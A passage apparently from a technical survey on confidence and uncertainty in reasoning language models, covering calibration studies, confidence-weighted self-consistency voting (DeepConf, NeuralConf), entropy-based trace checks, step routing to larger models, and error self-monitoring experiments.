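Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions not trained for long reasoning. Each model solved a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical figures throughout the main results, which suggests a copying error.

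Calibration improved even when accuracy barely changed. On trivia, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73% of the time and the ordinary version 72%, but the reasoning model had an expected calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. Reasoning models still rarely stated a confidence below 55%. On a harder set of factual questions, where R1-Distill was right only about half the time, its calibration error was 0.20.

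Yoon and colleagues also removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again:

| Reasoning on trivia questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Considering alternatives mattered most for calibration. When only the steps supporting the final answer remained, the model was about as badly calibrated as without reasoning. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, because it mostly stated 95% confidence when it was right and 65% when it was wrong.

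Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives. GLM-4's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.15 to 0.03. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end did not reliably help. Similarly, GPT-5's confidence in *ConfidenceBench* improved between low and standard reasoning effort but not beyond.

These results conflict less with those of Welch and Cheng than they seem to, because reasoning affects token probabilities and stated confidence differently. Suppose the model considers both readings of "a quarter of that number" and then settles on a quarter of 8. Once it has written "24 − 10 = 14", the next token is nearly certain, with a probability of perhaps 0.99. But the model writes its stated confidence as a separate judgement, which can still take the other reading into account, so it might report 70%. If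 it never considered the other reading, its reasoning contains no such doubt for the stated confidence to reflect. This fits the Matthau example, where the model gave only reasons to believe its answer.

The type of reasoning therefore matters as well as the type of score. Yoon and colleagues asked models for their confidence at eleven points along a trace, from before the first token to the end. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate, while the ordinary models' confidence showed no consistent improvement and sometimes became less accurate.

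However, the self-check in Welch and colleagues' experiments became less useful on all four tasks when they switched to the version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason. One possible reason is that their self-check uses the probability of a "yes" after the answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues had models assess their confidence as part of the reasoning. Visual questions may also be harder to judge, because a model that has misread an image can reason carefully from the wrong details. Testing both methods on the same models and questions would show which difference matters.

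## Judging finished chains of thought and voting among them

A model can assign a probability near 1 to its answer even after faulty reasoning, but several reasoning traces for the same problem may disagree. Software can count how many traces reach each answer, measure the model's confidence during each trace, or do both.

### Self-consistency

The simplest method is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The model writes several traces for one problem, and the software returns the most common final answer. Suppose the model reads the party problem correctly in 70% of its traces, answering 14, and answers 10 in the rest. A majority vote is then right 84% of the time with five traces and 98% with 25.

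Voting among many traces takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write 512 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Voting raised accuracy from 68% to 82%, but the traces totaled 277 million tokens.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts a hesitant trace as much as a confident one. Confidence-weighted voting instead adds up the confidence $C_t$ of every trace $t$ that gives the answer $a$:

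$$V(a) = \sum_{t:\ \text{answer}(t) = a} C_t$$

Suppose three traces answer A with a confidence of 1.0 each, and two answer B with 1.8 each. A totals 3.0 and B totals 3.6, so B wins with fewer traces. If the traces for B had a confidence of 1.4 each, B would total 2.8 and lose. To overturn a majority of three to two, the minority traces must be, on average, more than 1.5 times as confident as the majority traces.

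Any confidence score can be used to weight the votes. CISC (confidence-informed self-consistency), a baseline in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), takes its weights from one of four sources. But the traces' confidences rarely differ enough to change the result. Fu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and question set with 512 traces per problem. Plain voting and voting weighted by each trace's average confidence both averaged 83.0% accuracy.

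### How DeepConf scores a trace

Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, therefore also removes the least confident traces from the vote. It starts with a confidence for each token position $i$, based on the $k$ most probable candidates for that position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th candidate. A high value means confidence, although a negative logarithm usually measures surprise. A model that is sure of one token leaves very little probability for the others, so their negative logarithms are large and raise the average. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give $(0.02 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31$, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. DeepConf uses the top 20 candidates.

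*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the score describes the whole set of candidates and does not depend on which one the model writes. If the model samples the token with probability 0.01, the confidence is still 2.31. The score can also be misleading when two candidates compete and the rest are very unlikely. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 give 2.77, but 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give only 2.03, although one candidate is clearly the most likely in the second case.

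Averaging $C_i$ over the whole trace gives a score that Fu and colleagues also call self-certainty, after a measure introduced by Kang, Zhao and Song (2025). This average can hide a short stretch of low confidence. If a trace has 10,000 tokens with a confidence of 15, except for 500 consecutive tokens with a confidence of 9, the average is still 14.7. DeepConf instead averages over a sliding window, typically the 2,048 tokens ending at each position. A window that contains all 500 low-confidence tokens has an average of 13.5, which makes the drop easier to detect.

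DeepConf can use these values to score a trace in several ways. Lowest-window confidence is the smallest window average, and a related score averages the lowest 10% of windows. Final-part confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model works out its conclusion. The beginning of a trace is much less useful, probably because the model is still restating the problem and planning. When Fu and colleagues chose traces by the model's confidence in the first 10% of tokens, average accuracy fell to 81.9%, below that of the plain vote.

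### Keeping only the most confident traces

The table compares a plain vote of all 512 traces with a weighted vote of the 10% (about 51) that have the highest confidence in their final part. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7% → 93.3% | 82.3% → 87.4% | 69.6% → 83.9% |
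| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% → 86.7% | 82.6% → 75.7% | 60.0% → 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% → 89.4% | 80.1% → 80.2% | 63.3% → 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7% → 96.7% | 95.3% → 95.9% | 89.9% → 88.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% → 99.9% | 92.9% → 88.9% |

Across all 23 combinations, this filter raised accuracy in 16, lowered it in six and raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. Keeping the top 90% was safer but raised the average to only 83.3%.

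These competitions have only 30 problems each, so one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B is about one problem, and its fall from 92.9% to 88.9% is slightly more than one. The gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, about four problems, is harder to dismiss. Fu and colleagues averaged every result over 64 runs, each using traces from the same pool for the same problems. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling traces, but it doesn't show how the method would do on other problems.

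Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose 300 traces give the right answer with a confidence of about 15, and 212 agree on a wrong answer with a confidence of about 16. A plain vote and a confidence-weighted vote (4,500 to 3,392) both pick the right answer. But nearly all of the 51 most confident traces give the wrong answer, so keeping only those makes the result wrong.

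### Stopping weak traces early

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping weak traces before they finish:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces for the problem, called warm-up traces.
2. The software computes their lowest-window confidences and sets a threshold that only the top 10% reach (or the top 90%, in a more cautious version).
3. The model writes more traces, and the software stops any trace whose current window falls below the threshold.
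4. After each trace, the software checks the weighted vote. It returns the leading answer once that answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or once there are 512 traces.

The score of a trace's lowest window cannot rise as the trace continues, so stopping a trace once it falls below the threshold discards only what the filter would have rejected anyway.

On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's output by 84.7%, from 323 million tokens to 49 million, while accuracy went from 97.1% to 97.9%. The strict version cut output by at least 44% in every test but sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 82.5% to 78.1%. The cautious version cut output by 17% to 59% with little change in accuracy.

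Much of the saving comes from the fourth step, as these token counts for AIME 2024 show:

| Model and version | 512 complete traces | Weak traces stopped | Also stopping on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, top 10% | 355 million | 151 million | 78 million |
| Qwen3-32B, top 10% | 200 million | 140 million | 66 million |
| Qwen3-32B, top 90% | 200 million | 194 million | 88 million |

In DeepConf's cautious version, stopping weak traces saved only 3% of the tokens. Nearly all the rest of the saving came from ending the vote once the traces agreed, which a plain vote could also do without a confidence score. The fixed vote of 512 traces is therefore a weak baseline for judging how many tokens the confidence score saves.

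### Smaller votes and a learned score

Few developers can afford to generate 512 traces per question. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested DeepConf's scores with 128 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also trained an alternative, NeuralConf, a small neural network that takes the confidences of a trace's last 2,048 tokens, in order, as input. It doesn't receive the question or the text of the reasoning. They trained it on traces marked right or wrong to estimate the probability that a trace's answer is right, which is then used as the trace's weight in the vote.

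They trained NeuralConf on 600 questions from each of three sets and tested it on 300 others.

| Voting method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Science and mathematics exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Final-part confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Final-part confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

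Keeping the top 90% of traces changed the result on at most one question per set. Keeping the top 10% made the result worse, by seven percentage points on the exam questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this filter leaves too few votes when it starts from 128 traces, since only about 13 remain. NeuralConf did best on all three sets, but it beat the plain vote by only one or two questions out of 300.

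NeuralConf was considerably better at distinguishing correct traces from incorrect ones than at improving the vote. For example, if 100 of 128 traces are correct, giving the other 28 less weight improves the ranking of traces but doesn't change the winning answer.

Tests with even fewer traces gave similar results. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. With eight traces per problem, DeepConf got 33.4% of the problems right and a plain vote at a temperature of 1 got 31.6%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote's accuracy to 41.3%, a much larger gain than DeepConf's.

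*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, testing seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five question sets, with eight traces per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, five were, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

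In Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was associated with right answers when reasoning was turned off, but with wrong answers when it was turned on. A developer who checked this score only with reasoning off would give the most weight to the wrong traces when weighting votes.

### Confidence or length?

Models often write more when they struggle with a problem, so a trace's length can also indicate whether it is right. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested how much of DeepConf's lowest-window score comes from length. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used produced 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. The AUROCs below compare only traces for the same problem.

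| Ranking | MATH-500 (competition) | GSM8K (school) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, adjusted for length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa adjusted for length, the confidence score was no better than guessing. A longer trace has more windows, so there are more chances for one of them to be low. Confidence also drifts slowly, so a stretch of low confidence can last long enough to pull down the average of a 2,048-token window. When Mallappa extended the scored part of long MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest-window confidence fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the tokens first, which breaks up the stretches of low confidence, reduced the fall to 0.15.

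In a simulation of early stopping, confidence thresholds did no better than sampling fewer traces with the same total compute. MATH-500 left little room for improvement. The plain vote was right on 92.0% of the problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect way of choosing traces would have solved only one more problem. On GSM8K the figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, which left more room, but no confidence score consistently improved the vote.

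These results may not extend to the problems in Fu and colleagues' tests. About 44% of the answered MATH-500 traces and 75% of the GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window score was the same as their average confidence. Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2025 averaged about 18,000 tokens. But keeping the shortest traces takes no extra computation, so any confidence filter should have to beat it.

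### Whether the entropy falls steadily

Another way to judge a finished trace is to measure how the model's uncertainty about the answer changed from step to step. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) cuts a trace after each step, has the model complete the solution five times from there, and computes the entropy of the five final answers. Methods that stop a trace early use similar trial answers, but this one uses the whole sequence of entropies to judge the finished trace.

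Suppose the answers from the five completions of the party problem split two, two and one after the first step, split three and two after the second, and all agree after the third. The entropies are 1.05, 0.67 and 0 nats, so the trace passes. If they were 0.67, 1.05 and 0, the trace would fail because the entropy rose at the second step. Zhao describes the entropy of passing traces as falling at every step, but a trace also passes if its entropy stays level or rises by no more than 0.01 nats at any step.

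| Model and problems | Traces that pass | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 300 from GSM8K | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all 1,319 in GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

The second column gives the coverage of a system that answers only when the trace passes. On MATH-500, this would raise accuracy from 39.4% to 63.7%, but the system would decline nearly three quarters of the problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell as the number of rises increased, from 43.4% for traces with one rise to 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The total drop in entropy from start to finish was not related to accuracy in the first sample, because some traces settled quickly on a wrong answer.

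Longer traces have more chances for a rise, but in the sample of 300 the difference remained after Zhao adjusted for length. A larger concern is that Qwen2.5 was right on 63% of that sample but about 90% of the full set, an unexplained gap that makes the direction of the effect more trustworthy than its size.

A vote among three separate traces was also slightly more accurate than the entropy test and took less computation. Zhao ranked the same 300 problems by how well the traces agreed and kept the same share of them. Accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 68.8%, and the three traces took about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500. The entropy test has the advantage of showing the step at which the model became less sure.

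In the first sample, 31.2% of the traces that passed were wrong. If a trace contains a misreading, all five completions can continue from it and reach the same wrong answer.

### When traces share an error

Voting works because wrong traces usually scatter over different answers while right ones agree. It fails when most traces make the same mistake, because sampling more traces then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model reads the party problem correctly in only 40% of its traces and answers 10 in the rest, a vote of five traces is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15% of the time.

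Weighting votes by confidence could make the right answer win only if its traces were more than 1.5 times as confident as the others. But a model can be just as confident when it has misread the problem as when it has read it correctly, and then confidence doesn't help filtering remove the wrong traces.

Althoubi measured how often errors coincide by running Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. If a problem has $n$ wrong traces, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them agree is:

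$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong traces answer 10 and the other answers 16, the share of ordered pairs that agree is $12/20 = 0.6$. If all five answers differ, it is zero. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science. The increase also appeared when only problems where both settings produced errors were compared, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them, so it was not just a result of comparing different problems.

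Reasoning also lowered the average share of problems on which fewer than half the traces were right, from 37% to 14%. This is why voting still helps reasoning models overall, even though their traces are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they do make mistakes.

In a tax-law example from *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), eight of twelve traces gave the wrong answer, so the majority vote was wrong. All twelve used the same statute and the same facts about a family, but the majority treated the wrong relative as the taxpayer. The paper's method, which merges the steps of all the traces into a graph and weights them, gave the same wrong answer.

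Confidence can also be misleading when models search for information. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applied DeepConf to such models in twenty combinations of model and question set. Average confidence on questions that the paper classes as impossible was still 82% to 97% of the average at the difficulty level where confidence was highest. The traces consisted largely of text copied from earlier in the session, which is easy to predict, so confidence was high whether or not that text contained the answer.

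## Correcting and branching inside a chain of thought

Voting works on finished traces, so it can't fix the answer when most traces misread the problem. Software can instead check the model's uncertainty during the reasoning and intervene at the step where it is high. In the party problem, the best time to intervene is when the model works out "a quarter of that number", before it bases the rest of the solution on a quarter of 24.

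### Measure, compare, intervene

Methods of this type run a loop alongside the model:

1. The model reaches a checkpoint, such as the end of a reasoning step or the start of a line of code.
2. The software computes an uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the model continues as usual.
4. If not, the software has the model try several continuations, passes the work to a larger model, or asks the model to reconsider. The loop then starts again.

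*Reliability Scales Inversely* found that the rise in token entropy at a first error can fade almost at once, so the check has to come early. *AdaDec* (2025), a code-generation method, checks every token. When the entropy exceeds a model-specific threshold, it pauses and reranks the most probable candidates. According to Sharma and Chopra, it learns that threshold by logistic regression.

### Reasoning only at uncertain lines of code

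Reasoning before writing a whole program can make the program worse. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the fewest products that cost exactly $n$ dollars. A model that wrote the program directly compared all the combinations and got it right. When it reasoned first, it chose a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step. If products cost 1, 3 or 4 dollars and the total must be 6 dollars, buying the most expensive product first takes three products (4 + 1 + 1), although two are enough (3 + 3).

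Their method, UnCert-CoT, therefore adds reasoning only at uncertain lines. It checks the first token of each line after the indentation, because this token largely determines the logic that follows and is hard to predict. It uses one of two scores:

$$U_e = \frac{H}{\log V}, \qquad U_d = 1 - (p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $H$ is the token entropy, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different kinds of doubt. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the model gives "for" and "while" 50% each. The gap score $U_d$ is 1, its maximum, while the entropy score $U_e$ is only $0.69/10.37 = 0.07$. Zhu and colleagues got improvements from the entropy score with thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3. An even choice between two tokens falls below that range, since a score of 0.2 matches the entropy of an even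 choice among about eight tokens.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the model writes five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate for the next line of code, instead of writing a single line directly. The software keeps the candidate with the largest average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position.

The table shows how many programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open model for code, passed all their tests.

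| Method | HumanEval (164 problems) | MHPP (210 harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 48.1% | 23.3% or 24.7% |
| Reasoning before the program | 40.8% | 16.2% |
| Planning first, with examples | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| UnCert-CoT, entropy score | 55.5% | 26.2% |
| UnCert-CoT, gap score | 56.1% | 25.7% |

Zhu and colleagues give two different figures for MHPP without reasoning. Their headline improvement of 6.1% is relative to the higher figure and amounts to three more programs out of 210. With the entropy score, CodeLlama 13B solved six more problems on each of HumanEval and MHPP, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved one more on HumanEval and two more on MHPP. All of these results are improvements, but most are too small to rule out chance.

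Thresholds below 0.1 triggered reasoning at more lines and made the model do worse than with no reasoning. When the model wrote one piece of reasoning at each flagged line instead of five, its MHPP score with the entropy version fell to 22.9%, below both figures for no reasoning.

### Passing a step to a larger model

A small model can also hand over to a larger one when its confidence drops. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called STEER. STEER measures confidence using the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. It takes the highest raw score at each token position and averages these over the step. In mathematics, it averages only over the tokens in mathematical expressions.

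Converting raw scores to probabilities loses information. If only two tokens are possible, raw scores of 10 and 10 give each a probability of 50%, and so do raw scores of 2 and 2. In a test on competition mathematics, raw scores, entropy and the highest probability worked about equally well when few steps went to the larger model, but raw scores worked better when many did.

STEER separates confident steps from unconfident ones without any marked answers. It fits two bell curves, one for each group, to the confidence scores of all the traces in progress. For a step with confidence $\Phi$, the probability that it belongs to the confident group is:

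$$P(\text{confident} \mid \Phi) = \frac{\pi_c\, N(\Phi;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2)}{\pi_c\, N(\Phi;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2) + \pi_u\, N(\Phi;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}$$

The $\pi$ terms are the shares of steps in the two groups, and $N$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the groups are equally large, with means of 30 for the confident group and 24 for the other, and standard deviations of 2. A step with a confidence of 28 has an 82% chance of belonging to the confident group, and a step with 26 has an 18% chance. The small model continues if this probability reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. At a threshold of 50%, it continues after the first step, and the larger model takes over after the second.

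The larger model writes the step after the doubtful one. Only the first step of a solution is rewritten, so the larger model may have to either notice a mistake unprompted or build on it. The method also needs many questions in progress at once to fit the curves. When Lee and colleagues split 500 mathematics problems into ten groups and fitted the curves separately for each group, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.9%.

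The next table shows average accuracy across three mathematics sets and across three sets of other reasoning tasks, such as planning. The figures in brackets are trillions of arithmetic operations per question. The last column shows the expected accuracy from sending randomly chosen questions to the large model until the computation matches STEER's.

| Models and tasks | Small alone | Large alone | STEER | Random split |
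|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), mathematics | 36.2% (10.8) | 44.9% (29.4) | 44.9% (24.0) | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B), mathematics | 35.3% (2.5) | 38.7% (13.1) | 39.3% (8.1) | 37.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), other tasks | 47.8% (3.1) | 63.4% (8.8) | 58.0% (6.1) | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), other tasks | 27.9% (1.0) | 54.0% (5.2) | 45.5% (3.6) | 44.3% |

In mathematics, STEER was as accurate as the large model and needed less computation. On the other tasks, it was five to nine percentage points less accurate than the large model. It was one to three points more accurate than the random split on every task, and this comparison is a fairer measure of what the confidence score contributes. Lee and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each method, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

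The headline result is up to 20% higher accuracy with 48% less computation on AIME problems. The 20% is a relative increase, from 8.3% to 10.0%. These accuracies fit a set of 120 problems, on which the gain would be two more correct answers.

A competing method, RSD, uses a separately trained model to grade each step and has the large model rewrite steps with low grades. With Qwen2.5-Math, whose outputs the grader was trained on, RSD scored 40.5% and STEER scored 39.3%. With Gemma, RSD scored 43.8% and STEER scored 44.9%. A trained grader can therefore be worth using if it was trained on outputs from the model it grades.

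### Noticing an error

Asking the model to reconsider requires only adding a sentence to its reasoning and generating its response, without a second model or extra candidates. But the system must decide when to add the sentence. Many systems ask the model to state its confidence after every step and let it backtrack when that confidence drops. This works only if the model can detect and correct its errors.

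Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested the two abilities separately in four small instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7B). None had the training that produces long reasoning. The models made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far.

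Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that a failure was unlikely to mean the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace, using the reference solution but without seeing the stated confidences. This gave 2,017 traces with errors. On a separate set of human-labelled traces, Claude identified the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 traces with errors and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones.

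At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so these drops were a poor sign of an error.

The AUROC for telling sound steps from steps at or after an error was between 0.500 and 0.561 when comparing only steps at the same position in a solution. Without that restriction, the step number alone gives an AUROC of about 0.7, because every step after an error also counts as wrong, so later steps are more likely to be labeled wrong.

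The models also failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right when the steps before it are right, the whole solution has a $0.95^6$, or 74%, chance of being right. But the models' stated confidence in the whole solution was nearly the same as in the latest step.

These results fit those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that stated confidence became steadily more accurate during a trace in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones. These results cover only the percentages the models stated. Theron did not test token entropy at the same steps, so the models' token probabilities may contain a warning that the percentages lack.

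### Repairing an error

To test whether the models would correct an error, Theron cut traces off just after the first one and set both stated confidences to 95% in one version and 10% in another. A third version kept the original numbers and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step $k$ contains an error", where $k$ was the number of the faulty step. The models then continued each version eight times. Theron repeated the test with an added instruction in the prompt to re-examine earlier steps if confidence in the solution fell below 50%.

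The table shows how often the models went on to reach the right answer.

| Model | 95% confidence | 10% confidence | 10% confidence and the re-examine rule | "Wait" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, a low confidence number raised the share of corrected solutions by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points over a high one. The two versions have the same format, so the difference must come from the number. A low number doesn't indicate what went wrong, but with the re-examine rule it worked nearly as well as the "Wait" sentence for every model except Mistral. Most errors still went uncorrected in every test.

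The same low numbers reduced accuracy when they followed correct steps. With the re-examine rule, the share of Llama's solutions that ended correctly fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. In that condition, Llama used words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92% of its continuations, whether or not the step contained an error, so it was following the number without checking whether the step was wrong.

### How precise a monitor has to be

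Since these models don't notice their own errors, another system would have to flag them. Suppose a share $\pi$ of its flags fall on real errors, which is its precision. If a flag raises accuracy by $G$ points on a real error and lowers it by $L$ points on a sound step, the average effect of a flag is:

$$\pi G - (1-\pi) L$$

This is positive only when:

$$\pi > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For example, if the gain were 15 points and the loss 20, the monitor would need a precision above $20/35$, or 57%. Theron computed this threshold for each model from the gains and losses in the experiment.

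| Model | Ordinary prompt: gain / loss | Precision needed | Re-examine rule: gain / loss | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.5 | 35.8% | 15.0 / 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 / 13.0 | 56.0% | 15.9 / 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 / 7.6 | 67.3% | 2.5 / 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 / 18.1 | 44.6% | 35.0 / 9.1 | 20.5% |

A monitor that helps Qwen could therefore harm Mistral. The low threshold for Phi-4 is the least certain, because its tests used only 25 traces with errors and 18 sound ones, and the 9.1-point loss could be due to chance.

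The thresholds may also be too low for practical use. They come from comparing inserted low confidence with an inserted 95%, but a developer could instead leave the trace unchanged. When Theron kept the original numbers, Llama corrected 13.4% of its errors with the ordinary prompt, so inserting low confidence raised that rate by only 7.4 points. If leaving a sound step unchanged works as well as inserting 95%, the threshold rises from 56% to 64% for Llama and from 67% to 81% for Mistral.

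High precision is hard to achieve when errors are rare. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of the wrong steps but also flags 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 steps, it flags 8 wrong ones and 18 sound ones, so its precision is 31%. That is enough for Qwen with the re-examine rule but not for Llama or Mistral.

False alarms also add up over a solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the first error comes at the sixth step, the chance of a false alarm before the error is 23%. Theron counts all of these solutions as lost, which is too pessimistic. Even for Llama with the re-examine rule, the average loss from a false alarm was 22.8 points, so the expected loss is closer to five points.

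The formula applies to the other interventions too. Zhu and colleagues' low thresholds did harm because they triggered reasoning at lines that were already correct, which introduced mistakes. Passing a correct step to a better model mostly just wastes computation, so a system like STEER can tolerate more false alarms.

### High-entropy tokens in training

Uncertain points in a chain of thought also matter when researchers train a model to reason. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Words such as "however", "because" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had some of the lowest. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forks because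 the reasoning can take different directions there.

They then tested whether a model can learn from the forks alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every token in a trace contributes to the update. Their version keeps only tokens whose entropy $H_t$ is at least $\tau$, the cut-off for the top 20% in each batch. Leaving out the algorithm's limits on the size of each change, the update is proportional to:

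$$\sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_t \ge \tau]\; A\; \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first factor is 1 for a fork and 0 for any other token. $A$ is the trace's advantage, and the last factor is the change in the model's weights that would make the token more likely. The table shows averages over six mathematics sets.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
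| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training on the forks alone matched ordinary training on the smallest model and beat it on the two larger ones. The biggest gain was 11 points, for the 32B model on AIME 2025. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the other 80% of tokens instead, it did much worse. They conclude that nearly all of the improvement from this kind of training comes from the forks.

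Answers also became 24% to 61% longer, which makes the model more expensive to use and might explain some of the gain. Length can't explain all of it, because the 8B model's answers grew by 37% with almost no improvement. The evidence from other model families is weak. Llama 3.1 8B solved so few of the training problems that Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on answers from Qwen3-32B. It then did better with forks alone, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because the model's scores were so low.

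High entropy can be useful at a fork because it lets the model explore several approaches, even though a detector treats it as a warning. When Wang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature only at forks, accuracy on AIME fell. Raising the temperature there did much less harm than raising it at the other tokens, which could turn the output into nonsense. Reinforcement learning also left most forks in place, with about 87% of the high-entropy positions in the 14B model unchanged after training.

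### Penalising confident mistakes
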